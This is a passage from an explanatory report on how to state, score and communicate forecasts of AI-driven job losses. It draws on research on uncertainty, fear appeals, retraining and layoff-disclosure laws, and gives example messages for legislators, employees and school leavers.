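| Metaculus, December 2026 | US employment in 2035, compared with 2025 | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% (middle half) |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | Unemployment among new graduates in 2030 | 9.5% | 7.1% to 11.7% (middle half) |
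| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US employment in 2035, compared with 2025 | +3.5% | single figure |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Labour force participation in 2030 | 61.0% | 56.9% to 65.2% (middle 80%) |
| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation in 2030 | 59.3% | 53.1% to 64.4% (middle 80%) |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Lichtenberg | Workers displaced during the move to AI | up to 9% | 3% to 14% around an earlier estimate of 6–7% |
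| McKinsey, reported by Lichtenberg | Workers who may need a new occupation by 2035 | about 7% | 6 to 16 million people |

The median Metaculus forecasts for 2030 and 2035 are close to no change, but the range around each is very wide. Each forecast will sound reassuring or alarming depending on whether someone quotes only the median or only the lower end.

How much of the change a forecaster attributes to AI depends on the *baseline*, the forecast of what would happen without it. Metaculus uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection as a rough baseline. Its own forecast for employment in 2035 is 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference of nearly ten million jobs. But the bureau's projection already includes some automation, such as a 34% fall in the number of word processors and typists. Metaculus also asked forecasters what would happen if AI stopped improving, and their median was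 a 0.7% rise in employment by 2035. Measured against that baseline, further progress in AI lowers employment by 2.9 points, or about five million jobs. The second baseline came from a partly different set of forecasters, and the comparison leaves out any harm from AI that already exists. Both figures are valid, but a forecaster has to say which baseline they used.

A forecast's conditions matter as much as its baseline. Goldman bases its 9% figure on the assumption that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. Briggs also found that firms mostly automate jobs away when the economy slows, and the bank expects little effect from AI in 2027, when it foresees no recession. In Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists most often dated the start of the next recession to 2029 or later, and named a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause. If they and Goldman are both right,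 AI may displace the most people just after spending on it collapses. A forecaster who accepts Goldman's reasoning should give two figures, one for a year with a recession and one for a year without.

A forecast's conditions also have to go in the same sentence as its number, because they are the first thing to get lost when people repeat the forecast. The headline of HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives Karger and colleagues' figure for 2050 without saying that it applies only if AI progress is rapid. The article's text includes the condition, but a support worker who saw just the headline wouldn't know that the economists gave that scenario a one-in-seven chance.

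### What ranges and hedges do to trust

Forecasters often leave out uncertainty because they fear looking ignorant. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust, using five experiments with 5,780 people. Some participants read only a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, while others also read a numerical range or a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. One of the experiments ran in a live story on the BBC News website, so the result doesn't depend on paid participants.

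These were facts about the present, and a forecast may be different. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested predictions of sea-level rise. Americans who read the best and worst cases along with the most likely one trusted the scientists more than those who read only the most likely one. Adding just the worst case did not help. The gain also disappeared when the text added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. Job forecasters face the same problem, because some of the uncertainty about AI is impossible to quantify. They should say so anyway, and expect to lose a little trust.

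Stating a probability may also limit the damage from false alarms. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had people decide each night whether to pay to salt icy roads. Those who saw the chance of frost as well as the predicted temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. They were also less inclined to ignore the forecasts when accuracy fell. But participants learned within moments whether a forecast was right, while the support worker must wait years.

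### "Could", one number, a range or scenarios

A forecaster who writes that AI *could* eliminate half of some group of jobs can never be wrong, since nearly anything could happen. Readers have to supply the probability themselves, and a frightened reader will supply a high one. Other verbal hedges are better but still vague. The economist Guy Berger is "reasonably confident (not 100% sure)" that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026) carefully defines as something at least as bad as 2009 to 2013 that lasts longer. But one reader may take "reasonably confident" to mean 70% and another 95%, which imply a 30% and a 5% chance of such unemployment.

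A single number is easy to remember and check, but it looks more certain than it is. Forrester's article puts the loss by 2030 at 6.1% of jobs. On Metaculus, even the middle half of the forecast for total employment that year spans more than nine percentage points. Readers will plan for the exact figure, and critics will call the forecast a failure if the loss turns out to be 4%.

A range shows uncertainty, but people may think the truth can't lie outside it, so the forecaster has to say how much of the probability it covers. A range that covers the middle 50% of the probability will miss half the time, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Journalists also tend to quote whichever end makes the better story, so "3 to 14%" becomes "up to 14%".

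Scenarios help when the outcome depends on one or two big unknowns, because readers can see which conditions lead to which outcomes. But people remember the most vivid scenario and forget that it was one of several. If a forecaster gives three scenarios without probabilities, readers may also assume that they are equally likely. Karger and colleagues avoided this by reporting that economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

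A public forecast probably works best when it gives a central estimate, a range with its probability, and the chance of the outcome people fear most. The last matters because readers will ask about that outcome.

### Amodei's sentence, rewritten

Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years, but he gave no probability. "Entry-level" and "white-collar" have no official definition, and "eliminate" might refer to layoffs or to jobs that firms never fill. It is also unclear whether unemployment would have to stay above 10% or reach it only briefly for the forecast to be correct, and how much of the rise would have happened without AI.

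Amodei's job-loss and unemployment figures don't obviously fit together either. The report that Irwin and Brown describe counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If a third of them are entry-level, losing half of those would eliminate 5.3 million jobs. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November, a rate of 4.0%. Adding 5.3 million people would raise the rate to about 7%, even if none of them found other work or stopped looking. To reach 10%, Amodei must have been using a much broader definition of white-collar work or expecting the losses to spread to other jobs.

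A version that people could check might look like this, with illustrative numbers and his original deadline:

> By May 2030, the number of Americans aged 22 to 27 in office jobs will most likely be about 12% lower than in May 2025. There is a 10% chance that it will be at least 50% lower, and a 10% chance that it will be at least 5% higher. If AI stopped improving now, the most likely fall would be about 3%. There is a 13% chance that US unemployment will average 10% or more over some three-month period before June 2030. If AI stopped improving now, that chance would be 8%. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. "Office jobs" means management, professional, sales and clerical occupations in the government's monthly household survey. Both forecasts assume that no law halts the use of AI at work. If hiring for junior office jobs falls by another fifth in 2027 while other hiring holds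 steady, the chances of a 50% fall in young people's office jobs and of 10% unemployment will both go up. If junior office hiring recovers, both chances will go down. The next update is due on 1 June 2027.

The 8% is based on past unemployment rates. Since 1948, the three-month average has reached 10% in only two episodes, in 1982–83 and in 2020. That implies roughly a 9% chance in any three and a half years, and today's low rate is a reason to go slightly lower. Combining the 8% with the 5% chance from the chain gives about 13% (1 − 0.92 × 0.95). Amodei would presumably choose higher numbers, but separating the estimates this way would at least let him and his critics see where they disagree.

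Offering to bet on a forecast is a good way to find its gaps. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates the date when AI can do most knowledge work from the time it takes to spread through the economy, which already makes it better than most forecasts. But a reader who tried to turn it into a bet first wanted a definition of "knowledge work" and an agreement that jobs created before 2030 would count.

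### Scoring

Once the date has passed, a *Brier score* measures how good a probability was:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If unemployment never reaches 10%, the forecast of 13% scores 0.13², or about 0.02, while a pundit who said 60% scores 0.36. If unemployment does reach 10%, the 13% forecast scores 0.76 and the pundit scores 0.16.

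Forecasters can expect the best score, which is the lowest, when they state the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance is 13%. On average, a forecaster who says 13% will score 0.113, one who exaggerates to 60% to get attention will score 0.334, and one who says 0% to keep people calm will score 0.130. Exaggerating scores worse than reassuring here only because 60% is further from 13% than 0% is.

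One result can't show who is the better forecaster, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Readers need many forecasts to judge that, and also to judge calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When Metaculus forecasts give a 70% chance, the event happens about 70% of the time, but its questions about jobs run for longer than most of its others, so its forecasts on them may not be as well calibrated. A company with a single forecast for 2030 should add several for the next year or two, such as the number of support vacancies in December 2027, so that readers can start judging its forecasting long before 2030.

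### Revising in public

The AI Futures Project has shown how to revise a forecast openly, and also how confusing that can be. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and explained why. The group said it hoped to publish updates every quarter, but the next one was late. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained the delay and described "huge weaknesses" in their old method. In November the group admitted that even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to progress as fast as METR's estimate implied, and listed possible reasons for the mistake.

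The group also grades its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. So within a year, someone following the forecasts would have read that 2027 was too early and then that it was probably right after all. These changes are tiring to follow, but the reader can trace each one to its evidence.

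Sometimes only the description of a forecast needs correcting. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of experts would later pick each scenario of AI progress as the best match, but reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. The comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected both its report and the post announcing the report after readers objected.

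Revisions can reduce trust, especially if the first version sounded certain. Kreps and Kriner tested Americans' reactions to COVID-19 projections in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). They found that playing down the uncertainty could win support at first, but later reversals could weaken that gain or even lower trust in science. A forecaster who expects to revise a timeline should say so from the start.

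For the claims system, an update in June 2027 might read: "In December we estimated a 30% chance that a third of American support jobs would be lost by the end of 2030. We now estimate 20%. Insurers have taken longer than we expected to connect the system to their records, and we relied too much on test results in our first forecast. The next update is due in December 2027." The company should leave the old forecast online, with its date, so that readers can check its account of the change.

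### Signs of a badly stated forecast

- The only probability is a word such as "could", "may" or "up to".
- The deadline is a number of years from whenever someone last repeated the forecast.
- The evidence is about tasks that AI can do, but the headline is about jobs.
- It is unclear whether new jobs, or posts that nobody refilled, count.
- The figure has a decimal point and no range, or a range with no probability attached.
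- All the predicted losses are blamed on AI, as if nobody would have lost a job without it.
- A condition such as rapid progress or a recession appears only several paragraphs below the number.
- Nobody could say today what result would prove the forecaster wrong.
- Earlier versions have disappeared, or the number has changed without an explanation.

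## Fitting the message to the speaker and the audience

Even a forecast with carefully stated probabilities can worry a support worker without giving them anything they can do about it. Psychologists have studied how people respond to frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. They use the term *fear appeal* for a message that uses a threat to get people to follow advice. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, observed that risk warnings often contain the threat without the advice, and suspected that this was a key reason people react badly to them.

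### Controlling the danger or the fear

According to Witte's extended parallel process model, people judge a warning in two steps. First they consider how likely and serious the threat is, and they ignore the message if the threat seems remote or trivial. If the threat frightens them, they then consider whether the recommended action would work (*response efficacy*) and whether they could carry it out (*self-efficacy*). *Efficacy information* is the part of a warning that tells people what they can do and gives them reason to think it works.

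People try to control a danger if they believe they can avert it. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting whoever warned them. Witte uses the term "critical point" for the moment when the threat begins to outweigh a person's confidence in coping with it. If a warning includes no advice, people judge their chances from past experience.

Suppose the support worker reads that a third of jobs like hers may disappear. If she thinks a course would get her into other work, she may enrol. If she doesn't, she may decide that customers will always want to talk to a human, and stop reading about AI. She would then look calm in a survey, so low worry after a forecast doesn't prove that people have taken it well.

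Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, when European governments were insisting that their reactors were safe. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. But advice isn't enough if people don't believe they're at risk. In 1988 American officials urged some 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they didn't think the gas threatened them.

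### How well frightening messages work

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled experiments on 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

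| Type of message | Effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| With efficacy information | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without efficacy information | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Advises doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Advises doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Very frightening compared with moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

Frightening messages without efficacy information still worked, though less well than those with it, which is evidence against the claim that they backfire. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not make it more effective, though only 21 samples tested this. A forecaster who exaggerates to get people to act may therefore cause extra distress for no gain.

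Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which they defined as moving people away from the advice. A message that persuaded someone to take a course but also ruined her sleep for a month would count as a success in their analysis.

Other researchers think the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and six qualified. In these, frightening messages changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations more when efficacy was high than when it was low. *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters and others, 2018) went further and concluded that the evidence does not show that fear appeals have positive effects. Both sides agree that frightening people does little good if they don't think they can act.

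Two papers on fear appeals disagree about which kind of efficacy matters. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* gives most weight to self-efficacy, people's belief that they can take the advised action. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons and found that fear appeals were more effective when they included evidence that the advised action works, but that telling people they were capable of it made no significant difference. In a smaller set of experiments that varied the efficacy information directly, including it raised intentions and behaviour by about 0.8 standard deviations. That probably overstates the gain from adding advice to a bare warning, because some comparison messages told people the action was difficult or ineffective.

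### What carries over from health campaigns

If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, the most useful part of a warning is advice on what will protect people, which is the part a job forecaster is least able to supply. A doctor who warns about tetanus can truthfully say that a vaccine prevents it, but nobody can truthfully tell a support worker that a particular training course will protect her from AI, because AI may also be able to do the new job by the time she qualifies. A displaced worker who fills a vacancy also takes it from someone else, while one person's vaccination leaves plenty of vaccine for others.

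The effect sizes may not carry over either. Fear appeals moved university students by 0.34 standard deviations and the general population by 0.14, though the margins of error overlap. Effects on behaviour also tend to be smaller than effects on intentions. In *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, the most successful combination of risk and efficacy information changed intentions by 0.98 and behaviour by 0.45. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, includes only one study that measured behaviour, in which the frightening version did not get more people vaccinated.

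Studies of messages about threats that individuals can't stop alone, such as environmental damage, show no dependable pattern, though these threats may be a closer match to AI job losses. Bigsby and Albarracín found almost no effect for messages on the environment (0.06) and a large one for cancer (0.55), but Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for environmental and social topics (0.24) than for cancer prevention (0.16).

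Forecasters can still apply the advice to include an action, preferably one that people need to do only once. By that standard, "Book a free appointment with a careers adviser this month" is much better than "Retrain", which means months of repeated effort. Forecasters can honestly recommend the appointment even if nobody knows which jobs will survive.

### Does retraining help?

Recent American evidence on retraining is encouraging. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied people who took training paid for by the main federal workforce programme between 2012 and 2024. It compared them with similar people who used the same public services but got only help with their job search. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI gained about $1,000 a quarter in earnings before 2020 and about $3,000 in 2022–24.

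Most of this gain came from moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses that taught people to work alongside AI. In an earlier version of the study, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025) reported that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who took more general training. They also estimated that in 25 to 40% of occupations, workers earned more by moving into more AI-intensive work. Learning to use AI therefore raises earnings for some people, but it is risky to recommend by default.

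These results apply fairly directly to the support worker, since customer service representatives were among the most common trainees from exposed jobs, according to one of the researchers (Harvard Gazette, 2025). They also add to the German experiment, in which workers who learned that their occupation was exposed planned to move to others that were just as exposed. A message that names less exposed occupations should help more than one that only recommends training.

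There are several reasons not to promise her $3,000 a quarter. Nobody assigned people to training at random, so trainees may have been more determined or had better prospects than people who only got help with their job search. Their old occupations were exposed to AI, but AI had not necessarily taken their jobs. The gains were largest when employers were most desperate for staff, and hiring is weaker now. If AI displaced a million support workers at once and they all trained for the same few occupations, pay in those occupations would fall.

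### AI companies and forecasters

An AI company has data about its product that outsiders can't get, such as which tasks customers hand over to it completely. It should publish those data with its forecast, alongside official employment figures, because its users are not typical workers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) considers a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund and finds that dividing the money by occupations' shares of conversations with Claude, instead of their shares of American employment, would redirect $3.87 billion. Employment isn't a perfect guide either, since some occupations need more help than others, but a government should at least know which measure it is using.

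The company should also say how it would gain if people believed the forecast. "We sell this system to insurers" is more useful than a general statement about conflicts of interest.

If a company's chief executive and its economists seem to disagree, as Amodei and McCrory do, the company should publish both views together and explain why they differ. Otherwise readers may conclude that the company has no settled view, or that one of the speakers is talking for effect. A joint statement could give each man's probability for the same event and date, and state the assumption they disagree about.

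Independent forecasters have less inside knowledge but more freedom to say what they don't know. They should give separate figures for each occupation, because people tend to assume that a general forecast is about somebody else. To help readers see which news should change their minds, a forecaster writing about support work might say that tests show what the software can do, but that nobody has good data on how many insurers have connected it to their claims records.

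### Governments and layoff disclosure

Unlike an AI company, a government can make help available on the day it gives the warning. The help can be conditional. Under a bill Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October, a sharp rise in unemployment would allow people to claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as now, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). A promise like this costs little if the warning proves wrong, and workers can rely on it without guessing who will lose their job.

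California already pairs one kind of warning with information about help. Since January 2026, employers giving notice of a mass layoff have had to state whether they will arrange "rapid-response" services for staff through the local workforce board, through someone else or not at all, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Expands WARN Requirements*. The rule doesn't require employers to arrange these services, but workers at least learn whether their employer will.

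From July 2027, California employers will also have to say when AI has caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that the law, SB 951, will require the state to publish a summary of such job losses every quarter. The law does not change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or the size of layoff that triggers a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). A stricter earlier version, as California's Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) described it in April, would have required 90 days' notice of displacement by technology and a separate notice to the authorities when technology disrupted hiring. The hiring notice would have been especially useful, because firms may stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone.

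New York's experience suggests that asking employers why they are laying people off may reveal little. In 2025 the state began asking whether AI had played a part in large layoffs, and over the next year no employer said yes, Giella reports. Yet American employers publicly blamed AI for 142,393 planned cuts this year. It is possible that none of those cuts involved a New York layoff large enough to need a notice, but more likely that companies like to mention AI to investors and not to a labour department. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A better form would ask which tasks software has taken over since the last notice and how many posts the employer has left unfilled.

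New York's legislature has since approved a wider measure. As described in The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), it would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. In late August its sponsors were still calling on the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Since October, Connecticut law has required layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technology.

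Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Members of the House introduced a version in June. Neither has become law. Hawley has argued for the bill by saying experts project unemployment of up to 10 to 20% in the next five years, the range Amodei gave. This is some evidence that forecasts reach legislators, even if they don't change what voters want.

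### Employers and newsrooms

Only the employer can tell the support worker about her own job. It should address a named team and say what it has decided, what it hasn't, and when the team will hear more. If it still doesn't know by that date, it should say so and set another. This won't make a dismissal less likely, but it limits the time she spends guessing, and uncertainty is part of what makes job insecurity harmful. Gallup's finding that workers who feel respected are less afraid of AI is consistent with this, though it may only show that good employers dismiss fewer people.

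The employer should not say it has "no current plans" to cut jobs when the cuts need only a signature. Staff will remember, and they won't believe the next reassurance, even if it is honest.

Because headlines are short, newsrooms are more likely than other speakers to present exposure to AI as job loss. They should not report a finding that AI could do 70% of support workers' tasks as a threat to 70% of support jobs. Reporters should also give the source and date of any forecast they quote. Giella quotes Hawley's unemployment figure without saying whose forecast it is, so readers can't tell when its five-year period began. Reporters should also include a sentence on where to find help, such as the address of the local employment service.

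Researchers have tested only a little of this advice on people facing job loss from AI or automation. The table separates that part from advice based on other evidence or on argument.

| Advice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Give workers a figure for their own occupation | Tested | Exposed German workers planned more training, but were no more likely to ask for details of courses |
| Say which occupations are less exposed | Partly tested | Trainees who moved to such occupations gained, but nobody varied the message |
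| Keep exposure and job loss apart | Partly tested | Exposure figures raised training plans in Germany, and job-loss probabilities did not in the United States, but the studies differed in other ways |
| Include an action and evidence that it works | Inferred | Health experiments |
| Announce help with the warning | Inferred | Health experiments and the French poll |
| Tell teams when they will know more | Inferred | Research on job insecurity and layoff notice |
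| Make employers disclose AI layoffs | Tried, without a controlled test | No New York notice cited AI in the first year |
| Publish usage data, interests and internal disagreements | Inferred | Arguments about trust and outside checking |

### One forecast for three audiences

The same forecast can imply quite different things for different readers. Suppose 100 people work in support at an insurer, 15% of them leave each year for their own reasons, and the insurer cuts the team by a third over four years. The team averages about 83 people over that time, so the number who leave is

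0.15 × 83 × 4 ≈ 50

The insurer needs to lose only 33 people, so it can hire 17 replacements without dismissing anyone. It would have hired 60 without the cut, so openings for newcomers fall by more than 70%. But if other employers stop hiring too, and only 5% of staff leave each year, about 17 people will go and the insurer will have to dismiss roughly another 17.

The AI company with the claims system could write this for a legislature, again with illustrative numbers:

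> By the end of 2030, the United States will most likely have about 20% fewer customer support jobs than in December 2026, with a 30% chance of at least a third fewer. Much of the loss will probably come from employers not refilling jobs when people leave, so it won't show up in layoff notices, and young applicants will be affected first. We don't know how quickly insurers and banks will adopt AI support systems. We sell one of these systems and earn more if they adopt it quickly. You could pass a law now that extends unemployment benefits automatically if support employment falls by 10%. It would cost little if our forecast is wrong. We attach our usage data and comments from two economists who disagree with us.

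An insurer that is buying the system could tell its staff:

> This message is for the 60 people in claims support. The company that makes our new software sees a 30% chance that at least a third of American support jobs will be gone by the end of 2030. That is a national forecast, and we can't tell from it what will happen here. We will start testing the software on billing questions in February. We have not decided whether this team will get smaller. We will tell you what we know on 30 June, and nobody will lose their job because of the software before then. This month you can book a paid hour with a careers adviser, who will show you which jobs less exposed to AI suit your experience and which courses we pay for. Americans from exposed jobs who trained in 2022–24 earned about $3,000 a quarter more than similar people who only had help looking for work. Hiring is weaker now, so the gain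 may be smaller.

A careers adviser could tell someone leaving school:

> Companies still hire people for customer support, and it can be a good first job. There is a 3 in 10 chance that at least a third of these jobs will be gone by the end of 2030. Openings may fall faster than that, because companies often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. A support job is fine if you want one, but I wouldn't pay for a course that prepares you only for support work. Before choosing any course, I'd ask how many of last year's students found work and in which occupations. Nobody can promise you a job that AI will never affect, but we can look at the new figures together in a year.

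The probability is the same in all three versions. If the company gave legislators a frightening number and workers a soothing one, somebody would soon compare the two. The school leaver's version also avoids Hinton's mistake with the radiologists, because it recommends nothing that would be hard to undo if the forecast were wrong.

### Signs that a message has failed

A message can fail by causing distress without prompting action. To check for this, the insurer could ask its staff the same questions about worry, sleep and what they have done about their prospects a week before the message and two months after it. If worry has risen and hardly anyone has booked the adviser, the message has done harm and little good. The insurer should then find out what stopped people, for example whether the appointments clashed with shifts. If worry has not risen and nobody has booked, people may not have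 believed the message, or they may be avoiding the subject. Asking them what they think the forecast was would help show which.

Sixty people are too few to show a small change in health, so several employers would have to pool anonymous results. They could also send the message to randomly chosen teams a month before the others and compare the two groups during that month. Managers should never see individual answers, because a worker who fears dismissal won't admit to her employer that she can't sleep.

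The opposite failure is reassurance followed by surprise layoffs. The clearest sign is that a large share of dismissed workers saw no chance of losing their jobs when last surveyed before the news. An employer can also record how many days pass between deciding to cut a team and the team hearing about it. A labour department could compare what each company told staff in the six months before a layoff, what it told investors about AI, and what it wrote on the official notice.

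None of these measures would detect an employer that reassures its staff, keeps its word and quietly stops hiring. Detecting that requires counting vacancies and first jobs as well as layoffs, and asking school leavers who applied for support work whether anyone hired them.
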